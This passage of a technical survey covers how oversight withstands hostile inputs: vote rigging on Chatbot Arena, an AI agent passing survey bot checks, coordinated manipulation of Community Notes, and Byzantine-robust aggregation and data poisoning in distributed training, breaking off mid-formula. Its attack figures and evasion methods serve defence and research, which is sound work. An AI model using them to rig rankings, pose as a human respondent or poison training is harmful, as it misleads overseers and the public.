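Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model described earlier to the votes, which gives each language model a score. A high rank brings publicity and can influence funding and revenue, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

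Using simulations on past voting data, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that it would take 696 hostile votes to raise the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to raise the fifth-placed model to first. The attacker has to recognise the favoured model without seeing its name, which the study found was possible more than 95% of the time. The site's developers, who worked with the researchers, said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

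*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations on about 1.7 million past votes. The best strategies raised a model about ten places on average with 20,000 additional votes, roughly 1.2% of the total. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes.

The number of votes understates the work involved, because a given model appears in few comparisons. The 3,127 votes in the earlier study required about 206,000 comparisons. If the site allowed each account 100 comparisons a day, one account would need more than five years, but 206 accounts would need only ten days. A rate limit therefore offers little protection unless the site can also stop one person from opening many accounts.

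Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users when the researchers began working with its developers. The developers then started adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The study concluded that these defences together would make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues measured three other defences in simulation, with mixed results:

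- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote over and over removed about 80% of the gain from one of the simplest attacks.
- A statistical test for unusual voters worked until the attacker adapted. Detection then fell to about 20%, and the attacker gave up less than 15% of the gain in rank.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records cut the best attacks' gain from about ten places to six or seven.

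*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people could still manipulate rankings even if voters' identities were verified. The study used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, but some manipulations involved no false votes. A user can ask only about subjects or in languages where the favoured model does well, and then vote sincerely. A provider can enter additional models that take points from a rival. Each kind of manipulation raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and all of them together raised some by as many as 45.

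The rankings are also fragile when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. When the leading scores are this close, a very small share of hostile votes can decide the order.

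### Paid respondents who may not be people

An overseer can also recruit and pay raters instead of opening a vote to the public. Online survey researchers have long done this, and add attention checks to catch people who click through without reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys on its own. Across 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the checks, which included instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose non-human respondents.

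That result shows what an AI agent can do, but not how many paid respondents use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI may cause problems for survey research, but argue that Westwood and two later articles overstate their case and confuse different risks. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Even if AI respondents are still rare, an overseer can no longer treat a passed attention check as good evidence that a person gave the answers.

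The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by the psychologist Leib Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. He also found Facebook posts offering to buy and sell worker identification numbers for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A buyer gets an account that a real person registered, along with its work history.

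### What a verified rater can and cannot guarantee

A check that ties each account to one person, and keeps it tied to that person, makes the arithmetic of the earlier sections usable. Then f is the number of hostile people rather than hostile accounts, and each person has one vote. The check makes raters accountable, because a banned rater can't return under a new name and a signed verdict stays attached to the person who gave it. It also gives each rater a lasting history that an overseer can score against known answers, which would be of little use if raters could discard a bad record and start again.

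Passing an identity check does not show that a rater is acting in good faith. An employee of an AI company can prove their identity and still vote for the company's model every time, and fifty people who have agreed on a false verdict can all pass.

Verifying raters' identities also doesn't make them competent, and a majority vote among honest raters who are only guessing is no better than a coin toss. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were much more robust than Chatbot Arena's to the removal of a few votes. They think this is probably because of the experts and the questions, neither of which an identity check provides.

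### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If counting verified people isn't enough, an overseer can look at which people agree. In Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

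Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at its core. For rater u and note n,

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the quality of the note. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The algorithm fits all these values to the ratings together, with a penalty on large values. It estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, without labels for left or right, and the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. A note can appear publicly only if its quality i_n is above 0.40.

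Suppose 100 raters of average leniency rate each of two notes, and each note gets 90 "helpful" ratings. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of −0.5 and those on the right +0.5. In X's data, the overall mean and the average leniency are each about 0.17, so together they account for 0.34 of every rating. The remaining terms must explain the rest, which is 0.66 for a "helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "not helpful" one.

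All 90 supporters of the first note are on the left, and its 10 critics are on the right. The model can fit both groups exactly:

- Left: i_n − 0.5f_n = 0.66
- Right: i_n + 0.5f_n = −0.34

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.16, so f_n is −1. The note stays hidden. Another thousand supporters on the left would not change either equation, because the viewpoint term already explains their support.

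The second note has 50 raters on each side, and 45 of each 50 find it helpful. The average left to explain is 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.56 on both sides. Viewpoint explains none of it, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.56, which is above the threshold. The penalty on large values changes the two notes' scores to about 0.19 and 0.5, but the outcome is the same.

The anchor here is an assumption that people who usually disagree won't both support a bad note. Requiring their agreement limits what a large but one-sided group can do, which a headcount doesn't. But this tests for agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that, for 74% of misleading posts on X that had accurate notes, users never saw the note.

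### How few raters can change the result

Community Notes estimates a rater's viewpoint from their rating history, which the rater controls. A coordinated group can therefore build histories that make its members look like political opponents, then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, who include four members of X's Community Notes team, simulated this attack on the core model using 1.85 million real notes and 126.9 million ratings, without altering any live notes.

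Fewer than ten additional ratings per note were enough to push as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median quality over the threshold. Among all notes below the threshold, the figure was as high as 31.6%, because many were already close to passing. None of the worst notes, those with a quality score below −0.05, could pass with so few ratings. A handful of ratings could also push many notes that had already passed back below the threshold. The estimated cost of promoting one note was about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts.

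The model also has a flaw that lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's quality score. This can happen when the note's supporters all have similar viewpoints and the rating comes from someone further out on the same side. The algorithm in effect fits a line through the ratings across the viewpoint scale, and a note's quality is the line's height at the centre. A low rating at the far end tilts the line, which can raise its height at the centre.

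Truong and colleagues asked how many hostile raters it would take to damage the whole system rather than one note. They fed X's published algorithm simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the final result, but at about 12% the hostile raters changed that result enough to look reliable.

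Hostile raters who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, a hostile share of as little as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. How well these figures apply in practice depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones, and the algorithm missed many helpful notes even without hostile raters. Still, both hostile shares are far below the half that one might expect to need under a simple majority vote.

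The two studies describe very different amounts of effort, so a system that is hard to take over can still be easy to manipulate in one chosen case. X's data include about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 accounts, whereas promoting a single vulnerable note may take fewer than ten.

X has several defences outside the core model. It looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The four-rating requirement does little against a group that has already placed accounts on both sides. The search for similar accounts is more useful, especially if the group uses the same accounts on one note after another.

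In response to the work with Selvam and colleagues, X added a check based on ratings it had requested from contributors. If a note's score among these raters differs too much from its score among everyone, X doesn't show the note as helpful. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. This would raise the estimated cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from observed attacks, and it assumes that the group can't reuse its accounts.

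*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating how well each rater's judgments track note quality and giving the better raters more weight. The existing model gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has allowed for their viewpoints. On widely rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, the new method matched the existing model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Simulated coordinated attacks also moved the scores of targeted notes substantially less under the new method.

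## Combining model updates when fewer than half are hostile

A vote or a helpfulness rating is a single value. When many computers train one machine-learning model together, each reports a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, so a report can have billions of entries. Research on combining these lists when some are false gives exact thresholds for how many hostile sources an overseer can tolerate, and shows that this number falls as honest sources disagree more.

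Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the current parameters θ to n computers called workers. Each worker tries the model on its own data and computes a *gradient*, which lists how fast its *loss* (a measure of the model's error) would rise as each parameter increased. The server combines the gradients g₁, …, g_n with some rule F and takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction:

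θ_new = θ − η F(g₁, …, g_n).

Companies train this way to spread heavy computation over many machines. Hospitals and phone owners can do it to build a shared model without handing over their data.

The usual rule is the mean, which one hostile worker can set to anything, as in the earlier example with raters' scores. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that the same is true of any weighted average that gives every worker nonzero weight. The attacker must know what the other workers sent, which this literature usually assumes to cover the worst case. An agreement protocol among the workers wouldn't help, because they could all agree on an update without being able to check that its proposer computed it from real data.

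### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest repair is to take the median of each parameter separately. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) formally defines a similar method, the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it drops at least as many values from each end as there are hostile sources, every remaining value lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

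*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) worked out how accurate these rules are. If each worker has m examples, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

f/(n√m) + 1/√(nm).

The 1/√(nm) term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain if every worker were honest. With 100 workers, 10 of them hostile, and 10,000 examples per worker, this term and the one due to hostile workers are both 0.001, so the hostile workers roughly double the error. The median adds a term of order 1/m but needs weaker assumptions about the data.

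Treating each parameter separately can be inaccurate in large models. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change. Small errors of this kind add up over many parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), when the only assumption is a limit on how much honest gradients vary in any direction, the error with d parameters can be √d times the best achievable, or 1,000 times for a million parameters.

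Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead. One might simply pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two hostile workers can defeat that rule together. One sends an extreme update that drags the overall mean away, and the other sends exactly that mean, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates:

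1. For each update, find its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours among the other updates.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score.

Suppose a model has one parameter and seven workers, two of them hostile. The honest workers send 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13, with a mean of 10. The hostile workers send 25 and 100, which raises the mean of all seven values to 25. For each value, Krum uses the 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

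| Update | Sent by | Nearest three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | honest | 8, 10, 12 | 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 |
| 8 | honest | 7, 10, 12 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 |
| 10 | honest | 8, 12, 7 | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 |
| 12 | honest | 13, 10, 8 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 |
| 13 | honest | 12, 10, 8 | 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 |
| 25 | hostile | 13, 12, 10 | 144 + 169 + 225 = 538 |
| 100 | hostile | 25, 13, 12 | 5,625 + 7,569 + 7,744 = 20,938 |

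Krum returns 10, while the mean and the simple closest-to-everyone rule return 25. The median is 12, and the trimmed mean, after dropping two values from each end, is about 11.7. Krum happens to match the honest mean here, but other rules would do better with different numbers.

A hostile update can win only if no honest update has a lower score. Each honest update has n − f − 1 other honest updates around it, so its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours are at least as close as its n − f − 2 nearest honest ones. Honest scores therefore stay low when honest workers roughly agree, whatever the hostile workers send. The condition 2f + 2 < n ensures that the winner's nearest neighbours include at least one honest update, so a low score means the winner is close to that update.

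The guarantee also requires the true gradient to be large relative to the error in workers' estimates. Workers usually estimate gradients from small random batches of data, so even honest estimates vary. With ten workers, three of them hostile, the proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires a true gradient more than nine times as large as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Larger batches reduce this error, but gradients shrink as training approaches a good model, and the condition eventually fails. The proof therefore shows only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

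### Why one half is the ceiling

To compare rules, researchers use a *robustness coefficient* κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, whichever n − f workers are honest,

(distance from the rule's output to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates).

No rule can have a coefficient of zero if some workers may be hostile. Suppose there are ten workers, of whom up to three may be hostile, and seven send 0 while three send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest workers may instead be the three who sent 1 and four of those who sent 0. Their mean is 3/7 and their variance is 12/49, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 9/49, or 0.75 times the variance. The same construction for other numbers gives

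κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The denominator is the number of honest workers minus the number of hostile ones. As f approaches n/2, this difference approaches zero and the smallest possible κ grows without limit. When f reaches n/2, the server faces the two equal camps described earlier.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, used this measure to give the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a variant that averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Engineers had long preferred it because it does better than Krum in experiments. In the example with seven workers, averaging the five lowest-scoring updates gives exactly the honest mean. The "optimal notion of robustness" in the paper's title is the measure, defined as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. MultiKrum is not optimal, because when it averages n − f updates and n > 3f, its coefficient is at least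 four times the minimum any rule can achieve.

To see why, suppose three of ten workers send −1, four send 0 and three send 0.99. MultiKrum discards the updates at −1, which are slightly farther from the centre, and averages the rest to get 0.42. If the workers who sent −1 and 0 are the honest ones, the true mean is −0.43. The error is about twice the 0.43 that the argument above shows is unavoidable, so the squared error is about four times as large.

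With n = 100 workers, of which f = 10 are hostile, the minimum coefficient is 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues proved that Krum's coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6 and MultiKrum's is between 0.5 and 2.6. These ranges overlap, so the evidence for MultiKrum's advantage is still partly empirical. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, proposed a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Its coefficient is at most 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.29 here.

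### How honest disagreement lowers the ceiling

Under a limit of one half, a server with 45% of its workers hostile may be safe if all the honest workers have similar data. But a children's hospital and a cancer clinic will send different gradients even when both are honest.

Researchers describe this with *(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity*. Write ḡ for the mean of the honest gradients. Honest workers satisfy the condition if, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

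(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The left side is the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. At the model that suits the honest workers best on average, ḡ is zero, so G limits how much they still disagree there. B limits how fast their disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point.

Earlier theory mostly set B to zero, which rules out some very simple problems. Suppose one honest worker's gradient is θ, and another's is always zero because its data have no bearing on θ. The two gradients have mean θ/2 and variance θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. The condition holds with equality when G = 0 and B² = 1.

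Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all problems with given values of G and B unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Even below this limit, the honest workers' average loss can exceed its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · f G²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

Here μ is a lower bound on how sharply the honest average loss curves around its minimum. Any disagreement that grows with the gradient therefore lowers the ceiling below one half.

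The proof rests on two possible honest groups. Suppose there are ten workers, of whom up to four may be hostile, and their gradients fit these losses:

- Workers 1 to 4 have steep losses that are lowest at some point z.
- Workers 5 and 6 have almost flat losses that are lowest at 0.
- Workers 7 to 10 have losses as steep as the first four, but lowest at 0.

If workers 1 to 6 are honest, the best model is close to z, because the two with flat losses barely affect the average. If workers 5 to 10 are honest, the best model is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so any model it chooses is far from the best one in at least one of them.

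The error depends on how far away z can be. Workers 5 and 6 disagree with workers 1 to 4 about z, and G limits that disagreement. Flatter losses make the disagreement smaller, so z can be farther away within the same limit. B limits how flat the losses can be, since a flat loss gives a gradient much smaller than the mean. In this example, B² = 0.5 is enough to allow arbitrarily flat losses, so z can be arbitrarily far away and no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error. A smaller B limits both the flatness and the error.

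For ten workers, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the error formula takes these values:

| Hostile workers | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 2 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 5 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With three hostile workers out of ten, raising B² from 0 to 1 quadruples the smallest error that any method can guarantee, from 0.75 to 3 in units of G²/(8μ). At B² = 1, if a fourth worker is hostile, no method can guarantee a bound on the error, even though six workers are honest.

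The limit has a simple meaning when a share q of the honest workers hold all the relevant data and the rest send gradients of zero. In that case B² = 1/q − 1, and the condition on f/n becomes

f < q(n − f).

Honest workers with data relevant to the question must outnumber the liars. Honest workers without such data don't count toward the majority.

Allouah and colleagues tested the idea by training a simple classifier to recognise handwritten digits. Ten honest workers each had images of only one digit, and between one and nine hostile workers sent gradients with the signs reversed. The server blended each gradient with those nearest to it, then combined the results using Krum, the trimmed mean or one of two kinds of median. All four rules consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were hostile.

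Gradient descent with a robust rule also provably works whenever κB² < 1. If a rule had the smallest possible κ, this condition would match the 1/(2 + B²) limit exactly, so the limit can't be tightened in general. Real rules have larger coefficients and can lose their guarantee at a smaller hostile share. With ten workers and three liars, MultiKrum's coefficient is at least 3, so this result covers it only if B² is below 1/3.

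To use the threshold, an overseer needs a value for B, which describes only the honest workers. The server can't measure B from the gradients without first deciding which workers to trust. The anchor therefore includes an assumed limit on honest disagreement as well as the assumed limit on f. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest worker's loss. This value can be very conservative. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19 and the tolerated hostile share is less than 5%.

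### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Honest gradients vary from worker to worker, so hostile workers can avoid looking unusual by sending updates that stay within that variation but are all shifted in the same direction. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites two such attacks from 2019 and 2020 as evidence that replacing the mean with a robust rule isn't enough for a provable defence.

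*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that the shifts are undetectable in a single round but accumulate over time. Its remedy is *momentum*, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

m_new = βm_old + (1 − β)g.

This average cancels most of the noise in honest updates but preserves a steady hostile shift. If β = 0.9 and the true gradient changes slowly, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its original size. A shift of half the original standard deviation is easy to hide in one round, but it is more than two standard deviations of the averaged noise.

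This depends on the server tracking each worker from round to round. Gaucher and colleagues note that a server receiving noisy gradients can't reach the best possible error unless it knows which worker sent each update. Lasting identities therefore help even when the server can't tell from them who is honest.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, determined how much momentum can achieve. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in each honest gradient. Without momentum, the error that remains after long training is of the order of

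κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

Momentum removes σ² from this expression but leaves G². Matching lower bounds show that neither result can be improved for robust rules in general. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, likewise found that the error hostile workers cause by exploiting differences among honest workers never disappears, however long training runs. More data per round or more rounds can average out chance errors, but they don't remove differences between workers' data, such as those between the patients of a children's hospital and a cancer clinic.

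In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Ruan and colleagues used 17 workers, four of them hostile, and tried three kinds of attack. Momentum improved the results in every case, but they were still worse than those of a server that knew which workers were honest and averaged only their updates. On the digits, a gap also appeared with no hostile workers when the workers' data differed a lot. A robust rule gives less weight to unusual updates, and some of those come from honest workers with unusual data, so an overseer who uses one can get worse results even when nobody attacks.

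All these limits apply to a server that has only the workers' reports. A server that also has a small clean dataset of its own can check each update against that data.

### Arbitrary updates and poisoned data

So far we have assumed that a hostile worker can send any list of numbers. In a weaker attack, called *data poisoning*, the worker computes its gradients correctly but from data it has falsified in advance. Earlier work had found that both attacks do similar harm to the training loss, because in the worst case they distort the direction of the server's step equally.

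Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference in *generalisation*, meaning how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. They measured how much the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do well in training and badly afterwards. For a rule that averages the n − f updates that vary least, and for convex losses, hostile workers add an amount of the order of

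- f/(n − f) if they can only poison their data, and
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they can send anything and make up at least a third of the workers.

With 15 workers and five liars, these expressions come to 0.5 and 1. With seven liars, they come to about 0.9 and 2.6.

Unlike poisoners, who fix their data before training starts, the stronger attackers can watch the honest updates and change their behaviour when a single example changes. They can also send updates that no real data would produce. In simulations with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that arbitrary updates did more harm even when fewer than a third of the workers were hostile, but it is not yet known whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor.

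An overseer can use zero-knowledge proofs to limit hostile workers to corrupting their training data, a weaker attack than sending arbitrary updates. Each worker commits to a dataset, then proves that it computed its update from that dataset without revealing the data. The proofs don't show that the data are genuine, so the server still needs a robust rule for combining updates.

### What carries over to human raters

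The one-half limit and the median already applied to raters' scores. The trimmed mean also works on those scores if the raters have judged the same item.

Honest disagreement has a similar effect on panels of raters, and in one case the formula is identical. Suppose a share q of the honest raters know the answer to a two-option question and the rest toss a coin. An honest rater is then right with probability p = (1 + q)/2. If the panel is large and its hostile members know the answer and vote against it, a majority vote needs h > 1/(2p), as shown earlier. Substituting for p gives f < q(n − f), the same condition as for workers with and without relevant data. If 30 of 100 raters are hostile, more than 30 of the 70 honest ones (about 43%) must know the answer.

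The specific values of G and B don't carry over to raters. They describe gradients that every worker computes for the same parameters at the same moment, while raters often judge different questions and may have few questions in common. The same problem affects Krum, which can't measure the distance between two raters who have answered none of the same questions.

Hostile raters are also more limited than hostile workers. A rater who compares two chatbot answers can only pick one of them, and that choice becomes training data for the reward model, so hostile rating is closer to data poisoning. But the analysis by Boudou and colleagues assumes that poisoners fix their data before training starts. If developers collect comparisons in several batches, hostile raters can see how the model has changed and adapt, so the milder bound for poisoning may not apply.

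Robust training also has a different goal from oversight. It aims for the model that suits the honest workers best on average, whereas an overseer with a question of fact wants the right answer. Gaucher and colleagues point out that hostile workers "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses". If nine of ten reviewers miss an error in a proof and the tenth finds it, a median or Krum discards the tenth reviewer's report just as it would discard a lie. Protecting an honest minority takes information from outside the reports. Momentum doesn't help, because averaging a reviewer's verdicts over time removes careless slips but not a consistent difference in judgment.

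## A small trusted dataset as the reference direction

A server with even a little clean data can compute its own update and compare every other update with it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to *federated learning*, distributed training in which the workers, called clients, keep their data private. The server's operator collects and labels a *root dataset*, by default 100 examples. Google, for instance, had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create clean data for a model that predicts the next word. The root dataset is the anchor, and the server doesn't need to know how many clients are hostile.

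### How FLTrust combines updates

In each round, the server trains the current model briefly on the root dataset and records the change in its parameters, g₀. Each client i does the same with its own data and sends its change g_i. The server then takes four steps:

1. Compute the cosine of the angle between g_i and g₀, c_i = (g_i · g₀)/(‖g_i‖‖g₀‖). This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
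2. Give the client a trust score equal to c_i if it is positive, and zero otherwise.
3. Rescale every update to the length of g₀.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by the trust scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the server's own update is g₀ = (1, 0), and two of three clients are hostile.

| Update | Sent by | Cosine | Weight | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
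| (−10, 0) | hostile | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.995) | hostile | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.995) |

The combined update is

[0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.1 × (0.1, −0.995)]/0.7 ≈ (0.53, 0.54).

The plain mean would be about (−3.1, −0.07), which takes the model backwards.

Cao and colleagues used handwritten digits to test what happens without each part of the rule. When they kept negative cosines instead of setting them to zero, every attack raised the error rate to at least 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Without rescaling, attackers who enlarged their updates raised the error rate to 94%. The rule normally leaves the server's own update out of the average. Adding it with a weight of 1 let an attack designed for FLTrust raise the error rate from 6% to 94%.

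### Tests against hostile clients

Cao and colleagues ran the full method on six datasets: two versions of the handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs, tissue images from cancer patients, and readings from phone sensors. In most tests, 20% of the clients were hostile. The attack designed for FLTrust assumed an attacker who knows g₀ and every honest update, and who searches for the false updates that push the combined one furthest off course. On the photographs, the error rates were:

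| Rule | No attack | Attack on Krum | Attack on trimmed mean and median | Attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16% | 24% | 81% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 51% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 52% | 72% | 69% |
| Median | 25% | 64% | 75% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

Across all six datasets, these attacks left FLTrust's error at most four percentage points above that of plain averaging with no attack. FLTrust's error rates stayed similar as the share of hostile clients rose, until it reached 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean have no guarantee when more than half of the clients are hostile. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a stronger attack than theirs.

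The root dataset in these tests was a random sample of the same data that the clients held. To test the effect of a biased root dataset, the researchers drew a growing share of it from a single class, such as one digit. A representative root dataset would have 10% from each class.

| Data and attack | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
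| Digits, attack on FLTrust | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Clothing, no attack | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Clothing, attack on FLTrust | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| Photographs, attack on FLTrust | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm. The clothing results are the most worrying because, when 60% of the root examples came from one class, the model seemed to work well until someone attacked it. An operator who checks the root dataset only by training with honest clients could miss the problem.

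### What the theory guarantees

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem for any number of hostile clients. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, which rules out most neural networks, and that the root data and the clients' data come from the same distribution. If θ* is the best model and θ_t the model after t rounds, then with high probability

‖θ_t − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ.

Here α is the step size, and Δ₁ is roughly proportional to √(d/N₀) for a model with d parameters and N₀ root examples. The first term is meant to vanish as training goes on, leaving the second. Four times as much root data would halve Δ₁, but more honest clients wouldn't change it, because the formula doesn't include their number or the size of their datasets.

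The proof doesn't establish even that much. The first term shrinks only if 1 − ρ is below 1, and 1 − ρ is at least

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2αL,

where μ and L are the gentlest and sharpest curvatures of the loss. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), so the second part of this sum is μ/L, and the total exceeds 1 for every possible μ and L. If L is ten times μ, for example, the total is about 1.1 and the bound grows by 10% a round. Using a different step size in the same argument doesn't help. The claim also can't be true if every client is hostile. They could all send updates almost perpendicular to g₀, and because the server divides by the sum of the trust scores, even tiny scores would give the combined update nearly its full length. The model would move sideways in every round.

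With some honest clients, the geometry is more favourable. Suppose g₀ is exactly right and the honest clients all send updates in the same direction. A hostile client whose update has cosine c gets weight c, so it must trade influence against harm. If the hostile clients choose the most damaging c, the combined update still makes at least

2√h/(1 + √h)

of the progress that g₀ would make in the right direction, where h is the honest share. That is 83% when half the clients are honest, 48% when a tenth are, and 18% when one in a hundred is.

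Errors in g₀ change this. In the earlier example, suppose the honest update (0.6, 0.8) points in the right direction and g₀ = (1, 0) is 53 degrees off. Nine hostile clients can each send (0.71, −0.71), which gets a weight of 0.71. The combined update is then about (0.70, −0.58), slightly more than 90 degrees from the right direction, so the model gets slightly worse.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, proved a guarantee with the same division of labour for a related method, Grad-BANT. It also favours updates that align with a trusted gradient but penalises long ones instead of rescaling them. The theorem assumes that the squared distance between the trusted gradient and the honest average is at most η₀ + η₁ times the squared length of the honest average, with η₁ below 1. If clients send full updates, then after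 T rounds the average squared length of the honest gradient, which is zero at a best model, is at most

4Δ₀/(hγβ(1 − η₁)T) + 2η₀/(1 − η₁) + 2Lγδ₁/(1 − η₁).

Here Δ₀ measures how far the starting model is from the best one on the trusted data, γ is the step size, β controls how fast the clients' weights change, and δ₁ measures disagreement among honest clients. The honest share appears only in the first term, which shrinks with more rounds. If a tenth of the clients are honest, that term takes ten times as many rounds to reach a given size as it would if all were honest. The middle term comes from errors in the trusted gradient and remains however long training runs. A smaller step size reduces the last term. The theorem requires at least one honest client but not a bowl-shaped loss.

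### Testing each update on held-out data

Instead of comparing directions, a server can try out each update and see whether the model improves. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave an update u the score

ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ − γu) − λ‖u‖²,

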